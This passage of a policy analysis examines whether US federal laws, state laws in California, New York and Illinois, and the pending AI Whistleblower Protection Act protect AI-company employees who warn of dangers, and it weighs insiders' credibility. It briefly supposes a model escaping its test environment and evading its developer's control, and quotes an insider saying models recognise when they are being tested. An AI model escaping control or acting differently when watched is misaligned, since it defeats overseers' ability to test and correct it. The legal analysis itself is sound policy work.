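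If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the findings, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

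OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A researcher on the list can now talk to Apollo with much less fear of breaking a rule. But an employee who is not on the list and wants to warn the assessors about her managers cannot have a serious conversation with them unless OpenAI knows about it first.

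## What does current law protect?

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company believes a new model is likely to escape its test environment. She has told her manager twice, but the test is going ahead, and no statute forbids it. She describes the danger to a Senate committee without handing over any documents. The company finds out and fires her.

In almost every state, a US employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so the engineer needs a statute that forbids this dismissal. Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private companies, but it has passed many narrower ones, mostly for particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing. For each law, she has to find out whether it covers her and her kind of warning, whether it protects a report to Congress, and what she could win in court.

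A government whistleblower has a simpler case than one at an AI company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only when government employees make them. Federal employees also have a statutory right to give information to Congress, although they cannot sue to enforce it. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project calls it a "right without a remedy", according to The Employment Law Group's *New Bill Protects Whistleblower Disclosures to Congress*.

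### Laws that protect investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the fraud at Enron. Its whistleblower section covers employees of publicly traded companies and of subsidiaries whose finances are included in the parent company's accounts. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are publicly traded. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was about to list its shares in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Employees of a privately held developer generally aren't covered until it goes public.

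The act protects reports to any member or committee of Congress, so the engineer told the right people. But she must reasonably believe that she is reporting fraud, a breach of SEC rules or a violation of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. A model's likely escape does not fall into any of these categories. She would have a better case if the company had assured investors that it monitored every test and she had good reason to think this was false. Even then, the danger posed by the model would hardly affect her protection.

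An employee who qualifies has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, she can usually take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. She can win her job back, lost pay with interest and her legal costs, and the company cannot force her into private arbitration. The Supreme Court made these cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS* (2024), ruling that employees must show that their report contributed to the dismissal but need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

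The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, and it doubles the back pay. If the engineer earned $500,000 a year and was out of work for two years, she could recover $2 million under Dodd-Frank, compared with $1 million plus interest under Sarbanes-Oxley. But Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported a possible violation of securities law to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, had complained only to senior managers before the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

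A report that goes only to the Senate fails for the same reason. If the engineer suspected fraud, she would be safer sending the SEC a written report before or when she contacted the committee. If she feared only that the model would escape, the SEC would have no violation to investigate, so a report to it would not help her.

An SEC rule also forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in their 2024 complaint, and the SEC has applied it to private companies. However, the rule does not mention Congress, and a dismissed employee must depend on the SEC to enforce it.

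### Companies that sell to the government

The engineer's best federal protection may come from two laws about government contracts. One covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and the other covers those of most civilian agencies. Both protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. They also protect reports to a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee, so a conversation with a committee aide counts.

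These laws could reach much of the industry. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But OpenAI's contract was with a separate unit, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. An engineer employed by another part of the company might have to persuade a court that she worked for the contractor.

The engineer's employer could also argue that the danger had to arise from its government work. The laws' wording favours her, because it requires reports of mismanagement, abuse of authority and lawbreaking to relate to a federal contract, but not reports of danger to the public. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI company. The laws also exclude work for the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules.

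She would then have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Courts have interpreted those words mainly in cases about government employees. In a case about a chief of the US Park Police who had warned that she had too few officers, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The engineer could answer all three questions if she knew which security control was weak, when the test would run and which outside systems the model could reach. Someone who gave a general warning of extinction, as Jacob Coxon did, would probably find it harder to meet this standard.

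If an AI company with a federal contract fired an employee for a protected disclosure, she would have three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The inspector general would investigate, and the head of the agency could order the company to reinstate her and pay her back pay, damages and legal costs. If the agency refused or took more than 210 days, she could sue in federal court.

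### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses a different risk, that the company will sue the engineer or ask prosecutors to charge her. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants.

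The engineer's warning does not meet that last condition because she does not suspect a violation. The act also does not define "government official", though a court would probably include a senator. Even someone who qualifies gets only a defence against trade-secret claims. The act does not protect their job or expressly prevent a company from suing them over a broken confidentiality agreement.

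### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes whistleblower protections written for the AI industry. They took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if the warning comes from certain employees, concerns harm above a high threshold, and goes to a recipient on a short list.

To be protected when warning of a danger that breaks no law, the engineer must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An engineer who designs test environments probably qualifies, but one who works on training and notices the weakness by chance may not. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower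 Protections in SB 53* argues that the definition could include anyone responsible for information security or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide.

Contractors do not qualify for whistleblower protection under California's AI law, even though companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that early drafts would have protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes to the bill that include removing contractors and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

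The law also applies only to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. More may qualify now, but an engineer at another company might first have to prove how much computing power her employer had used, which companies often keep secret.

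Next comes the threshold of harm. The engineer must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

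- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An escape from a test environment fits the third description, but the engineer still has to foresee enormous harm. A model with a small chance of causing $2 billion in damage might meet the $1 billion threshold, if a court considered that chance material, while a model certain to cause $900 million in damage would not. Nothing made public suggests that the Hugging Face breach injured anyone or cost close to $1 billion. An employee who had predicted that breach exactly might therefore have had no protection, unless she could show that much worse harm was also possible.

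Even if the engineer meets all these conditions, SB 53 may not protect her if she told the wrong people. The statute, as published by FindLaw, covers reports to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with power to investigate the problem. It does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law also does not explicitly protect statements to the public. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR either, so it would not clearly protect a safety researcher fired for talking to them.

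The engineer would have stronger legal protection if she called the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. But the institute doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and says no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A Senate committee could start questioning the company the same week.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its framework also breaks state law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee, in any industry, who reasonably suspects a violation. If a framework promised to monitor models during internal tests and nobody was doing so, an employee could report that with that protection, whatever her job and however small the likely harm.

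The general statute protects reports to a government agency and information given to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". The quoted phrase could well include a Senate committee that had already opened an inquiry. But a company can limit what its employees can report by keeping its framework vague.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report dangers internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. Such a channel could have brought the two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring to the board. But the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the employee. She can file an internal report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only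 if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported fear could therefore lose her job without a remedy under SB 53 if the company learned her name.

The law is strongest once a case reaches court. The engineer would have to show that her protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge could order temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether her treatment might deter colleagues from speaking up. She could also recover damages and legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as a large developer.

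No suit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public by early December 2026. In the nearest case, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June. According to Claims Journal, Kim says that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his proposals for safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. The dismissal came before SB 53 took effect, so Kim alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge under other California law.

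Kim is relying on a law about violations, so his complaint has to frame a safety warning as a warning about illegal acts. He alleges he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If the court accepts that argument, engineers who foresee an illegal result may gain some protection under ordinary California law. But a court could also decide that predicting an offence is too different from reporting one.

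### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law suits the engineer much better. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* describes the version in force since January 2022. The law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They do not need to identify a broken law or foresee 50 casualties. The law also explicitly protects reports to Congress, its members, their staff and its committees.

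Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The engineer told her manager twice. She could have skipped this step if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed her supervisor already knew and would do nothing.

The whistleblower would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. The court could order the company to reinstate her, compensate her for lost pay and benefits, and pay a penalty of up to $10,000. If the retaliation was wilful or malicious, the court could also award punitive damages. The company would have a defence if it fired her for another reason, and the statute does not hold employers to California's demanding standard of proof. If her claim had no basis in law or fact, the court could make her pay the company's legal fees.

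Her main difficulty would be that New York's law is mostly useful to people who work in New York. Several AI companies have offices there, but much of the industry's research takes place around San Francisco.

New York also has a law for frontier developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As signed in December 2025, it would have protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March 2026 removed the whistleblower section. This affects the engineer less than it would in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers dangers that break no law and protects reports to Congress. Once the RAISE Act is in force, the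 general law should also protect her if she reports a RAISE Act violation. But unlike California, New York will not require developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of three states: California, New York and Illinois. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many duties start in 2028. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's. It covers the same employees, sets the same threshold of harm and also leaves "federal authority" undefined.

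The Illinois version is harder to enforce. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates no private right to sue and lists no penalty for retaliation. The engineer would therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law amends to protect reports that a developer has violated the new law.

That general act may help her more than the AI law does. It already protects employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois therefore belongs with New York, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. It is less clear whether the act protects disclosures to Congress. It covers disclosures to a "government or law enforcement agency" and to public bodies conducting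 investigations, but these provisions do not mention Congress.

### The European Union's channel

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. People who work with an AI developer can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected those who report such breaches, including contractors and board members as well as employees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, unlike SB 53, the directive also covers family members. It protects some public statements too, for instance when a danger is imminent. The engineer would still need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but these are easier to establish because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. However,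 the act may not cover a model that the company has only tested internally. Someone employed in San Francisco would also struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal in the US, and it would not protect her report to the Senate.

### Where this leaves the engineer

| Law | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Protects a report to Congress? | Main remedy | Is the engineer protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
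| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Yes | Reinstatement and back pay | No, unless she reports suspected fraud at a public company |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | Not without a report to the SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay | No |
| Federal contractor laws | Yes | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Probably, if her employer is a contractor |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | Probably | Immunity from trade-secret claims | No |
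| California's SB 53 | Only above the catastrophic threshold | Unclear | Damages and court orders | Doubtful |
| California's general law | No | Possibly, during an inquiry | Damages and court orders | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | Reinstatement and lost pay | Probably, if she works in New York |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No whistleblower section | No | None | No |
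| Illinois's general law | Yes | Unclear | Reinstatement and back pay | Possibly, if she works in Illinois |
| Illinois's AI law (from January 2027) | Only above the catastrophic threshold | Unclear | No right to sue under the act | Doubtful |
| EU whistleblower directive | No, but the AI Act makes more dangers unlawful | No | Varies by country | Probably not, if she works in the United States |

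The main gap in current law is that it doesn't reliably protect employees who warn of serious dangers when no law has been broken. If the engineer worked for a public company and told the same committee that it had misled investors about its revenue, federal law would protect her in every state. If she warns that a model may break out and attack other people's computers, her protection depends on whether her employer has a government contract and which state she works in. Two engineers on the same team could therefore give the committee identical warnings and have different rights because one works in San Francisco and the other in New York.

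A lawyer could improve the San Francisco engineer's position by checking for a federal contract, comparing the test with the company's published framework and sending the same warning to the attorney general. These steps take time, and the test may be days away. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give both engineers the same federal protection. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending in early November.

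## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give an engineer fired for warning a Senate committee a federal claim against her company, regardless of the state she worked in. She would not have to identify a law the company had broken or work for a government contractor. The Act would offer much less protection to people who warn the public or an outside safety group. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

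### What employees could report

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. Technology is emerging if it roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time, so a weakness in the security around an old model might not count. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 fits this definition closely. He would not have had to show that a theft was likely or would have hurt anyone.

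An "AI violation" can be any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition is the bill's main change for AI workers because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law.

The engineer would rely on the second meaning. A model can escape and attack other computers without anyone acquiring it, so her warning is not clearly about a security vulnerability. But she can describe a specific danger if she knows which control is weak and when the test will run. She can also point out that her manager ignored her twice.

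The bill would protect the engineer even if she were wrong, as long as she reasonably believed that she was reporting a vulnerability or a violation. Under similar laws, courts usually ask whether the employee sincerely believed it and whether someone with the same training and information could have agreed. The engineer would still be protected if the test went ahead without incident.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could leave some whistleblowers unprotected. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They fear that an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic response. This somewhat overstates the employee's burden, since she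 would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording could still hurt the first person to notice a problem. If the company fired her the day after she told her manager, it could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when she made the report. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

### Who could report, and to whom

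The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it doesn't limit coverage to people who work on safety or set a minimum for the employer's computing power. Its definition of AI includes almost any system that learns from data, except common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The bill could therefore protect a hospital technician who reports a dangerous diagnostic system.

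An employee could report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Unlike New York's law, the bill doesn't mention congressional aides, but a court would probably treat a report to a committee's staff as a report to the committee. Inside the company, she could tell her supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. She could go to Congress without telling the company first. The bill would also protect people who testify in a congressional investigation or assist one.

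However, the Act protects only lawful conduct. An employee who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence could lose protection, even if the evidence was alarming.

### The complaint and the remedies

A dismissed employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, she could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

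The bill would give whistleblowers 90 days to file an initial complaint, because it borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. An engineer who waited four months after her dismissal to call a lawyer would probably lose her case.

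The aviation procedure otherwise favours employees, and it holds companies to the same demanding standard of proof as SB 53. If investigators found reasonable cause to believe an employee, the department could order the company to take her back while the company contested the finding. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to let courts issue orders protecting employees during a case, which could help before the investigators finish.

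An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into arbitration first.

Applying the bill to people who have already spoken shows where its limits lie:

| Who | What they did | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|---|
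| Two OpenAI employees | Emailed executives about poor monitoring | Probably, as an internal report of a danger |
| William Saunders | Told the Senate that engineers could steal models | Yes, even though he had already left |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement | No, because refusing is not a disclosure |
| Tomek Korbak | Discussed an investigation with METR | No, because METR is not a listed recipient |
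| Jacob Coxon | Published warnings on X | No, because he addressed the public |

Coxon had also raised concerns with his bosses, and the bill could cover those conversations. But a general warning about superintelligence might not describe a danger specific enough to qualify.

### Eighteen months in Congress

The controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that they needed a new law, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, according to the official Senate record. Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House, according to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy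 group that has made the legislation a priority.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the Senate committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. A year later it was still pending, so on 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as nearly identical to the original bill's and thought the amendment gave them their best chance of a vote.

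The Congressional Record lists more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that senators submitted that day. The Senate ordered Grassley's to "lie on the table", which meant that senators could still take it up later. Early reports about the final defence bill focused on chip exports, and none appears to have confirmed that the whistleblower amendment survived. Negotiators may well have left it out.

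In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess, according to Legal 500. The bill was still pending in November, so a senator presumably objected, but none appears to have said so publicly. Party leaders usually ask senators in advance whether they would object, so one senator can stop a bill without explaining why on the Senate floor.

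Rand Paul and Ted Cruz blocked other AI safety bills that month, but that is weak evidence that either of them blocked this one. Paul had objected to a broad mandate on AI products, and Grassley's bill would not require any company to change its products.

If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors will have to start again in committee, probably one chaired by Bernie Sanders. With the Senate majority that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Grassley and Hawley could supply two. Reintroducing the bill would also let the sponsors correct its wording.

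### The rival proposals in the House

Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in a much larger draft released on 4 June 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) puts these protections in the same part as its rules on transparency and independent checks. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft's main duties would fall on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Grassley's bill would also cover smaller companies and businesses that only use AI.

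Sayidali and colleagues write that the House draft and Grassley's bill both include a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. But they consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and praise the House draft only "to an extent".

The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. None of the main duties Saxena lists for that bill would stop a company from firing someone who reported that the company had neglected those duties.

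The FRONTIER Act and Grassley's bill would work better together. Grassley's bill would protect employees who report any AI-related violation of federal law, which would include a breach of any duty in the FRONTIER Act. If a developer hid an incident that it had to disclose, an engineer could report the omission without proving that the incident was dangerous.

Passing the FRONTIER Act alone could leave some employees worse off. The version its sponsors introduced would override state laws on how companies develop AI, and Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If that removed California's AI whistleblower section, employees there might lose its protection without gaining a federal one. Their rights under general state whistleblower laws should survive, because the original draft preserved state laws that are not specifically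 about AI. Trahan's November revision would also leave stricter state laws in place.

### What the bill's supporters would add

The bill's supporters have also found gaps in it. Sayidali and colleagues identify three, the first being that the bill would help an employee only after she had spoken up. A company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to override her rights under the bill, but it could still ask her to sign one that appeared to forbid reporting to Congress. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

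The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already has a rule against impeding reports, under which it can punish a company for the wording of a contract even if the contract stopped nobody from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar ban for AI companies, covering any agreement that a worker could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report.

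The second gap is that the bill leaves out academics and other outside researchers who test a model without payment, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. It may also leave out staff of an evaluation organisation if the AI company does not pay for their work. A company could respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting off such a tester's access, and the bill would give the tester no claim against the company.

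Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has a written agreement with a company giving them access to a non-public system. This would help evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but not someone who tests a public chatbot without permission. It also would not make METR a protected recipient of disclosures, so an AI company's employee would still take a risk by talking to METR's staff.

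The third gap is that the bill provides double back pay but does not mention equity. Courts have disagreed about how to value shares that an employee has not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity.

An engineer on that salary who was out of work for two years would lose about $1.1 million. Double back pay would give her about $2.2 million if it included equity, but between $960,000 and $1.25 million if it covered only cash, which is roughly what she lost. Losing shares that had already vested, as Kokotajlo was threatened with, could cost much more. Sayidali and colleagues think that one sentence making it unlawful to take back equity in retaliation would remove the doubt.

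They also credit the defence amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them.

Gitau and colleagues propose a longer list of changes. The most important may be protecting people who report violations of state AI laws, because most rules for frontier developers are state rules. Under the current text, an engineer who reported that her company had broken its California safety framework would be protected only if she also pointed to a federal violation or a substantial and specific danger.

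They would also presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company could show otherwise. Workers on visas could get permission to stay and work for up to two years if retaliation threatened their immigration status, and could renew it while their complaint was pending. A company that retaliated could face a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

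Their most ambitious proposal would protect some public warnings. An employee could go public if official channels had failed, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believed reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. The last condition might apply to a large share of frightened employees, so companies would have good reason to oppose it. An exception limited to imminent dangers and failed reports would be easier to defend.

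### Objections to the bill

Public opposition to the bill has been mild. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that, at most, it "doesn't go far enough". The institute's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of California's vetoed AI safety bill approved of SB 53, which included whistleblower protections. Still, a company could reasonably raise several objections.

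Companies might worry most that employees would reveal trade secrets or help someone steal a model. A detailed report about a security hole is useful to a thief, and hundreds of congressional offices could receive it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers must weigh disclosures against legitimate trade secrets, but argues that Grassley's bill protects employers' interests.

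The bill limits the risk by protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company. An employee who published details of a model's design would not be protected. But the bill sets no rules for how Congress stores a sensitive report, and it leaves open whether a company could bring a trade-secret claim over one. The existing immunity from such claims covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, so an employee who revealed a secret to explain a danger that broke no law might still be sued, though she could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation. Congress could help both companies and employees by creating a secure channel for technical details and extending the immunity to reports made through it.

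Another objection is that the standards are vague. Judges can draw on decades of cases about "substantial and specific danger", though few if any concern AI. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The objection is stronger against "failure to appropriately respond", which supporters of the bill also want to remove. Replacing that phrase with "substantial and specific danger" would answer much of the objection and protect more people.

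Employers could also object that a worker who expects to lose her job might make a weak safety claim to gain leverage. Once she had reported a danger, a manager might hesitate to dismiss her even for poor work, because the company would need clear and convincing evidence to defend the decision. The aviation procedure does little to deter bad-faith complaints, since the Labor Department can make an employee pay at most $1,000 of the company's legal fees.

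The reasonable-belief test should defeat many such claims, and a company that has documented an employee's poor performance well could still win. The department also seems willing to reject complaints. Gitau and colleagues report that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 filed under Sarbanes-Oxley. But they also report that many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, so the figure does not show how many were weak. The 90-day presumption would strengthen this objection, because an employee could file a report just before an expected dismissal.

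### A whistleblower office that pays rewards

Even a much stronger version of the bill would aim only to restore what an employee had lost. Beri and Baker, who studied 30 famous whistleblowers, favour a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would also pay for useful information. Grassley's bill creates no such office and offers no rewards.

The usual model for whistleblower awards is the SEC's programme. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive 10–30% of the money it collects if the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC chooses the percentage, paying more for important information and continued help, and less if the person took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. If an employee tells her company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on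 the day she told the company.

If her information led to a $20 million penalty, she would receive between $2 million and $6 million, which might compensate her for losing a career at an AI company. But if she thought her tip had a 10% chance of producing that penalty, the expected reward would be only $200,000 to $600,000, less than many AI researchers have at stake in shares.

The formula works badly for AI because there is often no large fine to share. The SEC has charged two investment advisers with exaggerating their use of AI, as Legal 500 mentions, but their penalties totalled $400,000, well below the programme's threshold. Even without a threshold, a 30% award from SB 53's maximum civil penalty would be $300,000, about half a year's pay for the Anthropic engineer in the earlier example.

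If the reward is a percentage of the penalty, a person who reports a danger that breaks no law receives nothing. Paying a percentage could also reward people for waiting too long. An engineer who persuaded her company to stop an unsafe test might prevent any violation and earn nothing, while a colleague who waited until the model attacked someone could report an offence and receive millions.

The False Claims Act could help in some cases. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15–30%. An employee might use it if her company had lied to the Defense Department about the safety of a model it was selling, but not merely because the model was dangerous.

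Congress could solve part of the problem by giving AI developers federal safety duties, with large fines for breaking them. Dangers that break no law would bring in no fines, so an office would need another source of money for awards in those cases. It could pay fixed awards from a public fund, perhaps based on the earnings an employee had given up. Ten awards a year, each worth two years' pay at the Anthropic median, would cost about $11 million.

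Deciding who deserved an award would be harder, because if a company fixed a weakness after a warning, nobody could be sure that a disaster would otherwise have followed. The office would need engineers to test claims and the legal power to obtain the company's records. It could then pay for information that proved accurate and led to a significant safety improvement, without calculating how much harm the warning had prevented.

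## How much weight should an insider's account carry?

When someone from an AI company asks to talk, a congressional committee needs some way to tell whether their warnings are accurate. The person's job title is only a rough guide, because someone who can reliably report that a test was skipped may still be a poor judge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### What Coxon saw, heard and predicted

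An insider's account usually mixes claims about what the speaker saw, what colleagues believe and what will happen. Jacob Coxon made all three kinds when he resigned from Anthropic. He said models could tell when someone was testing them, calling this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He also said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. He predicted things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to *International Business Times*.

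Access and expertise help most with the first kind of claim. Coxon worked with the models and had the training to understand what he saw. Other people can also check such claims, because tests leave transcripts. What an insider has not seen can be just as informative. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A senator who claimed that Coxon said he saw Anthropic cut corners would be misquoting him.

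Insiders are less reliable on what their colleagues believe. They hear frank conversations that outsiders don't, but mostly among their own friends and teammates. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists eight other people who publicly shared Coxon's concern within days, six of whom still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This confirms that some serious people in the industry share it, but doesn't show how many, because colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply.

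Motives are even harder to judge. In September Coxon believed that the companies' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. At a Stanford event in November he said the companies "only give lip service to slowing down", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The two statements can be reconciled if the leaders want to slow down but are under commercial pressure to go faster, but a committee would be unwise to base a law on either statement.

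Insiders' expertise and access help least with forecasts. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 70%, while Evan Hubinger says only that it is above 10%. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that both figures assume no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both men work closely with AI models, so the difference between their estimates suggests that such access isn't enough to settle the question.

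Measurements of today's models don't settle it either. METR (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, with the Forecasting Research Institute. It noted significant disagreement about what tests of AI's research ability imply for the future.

### Reasons to doubt the people who speak

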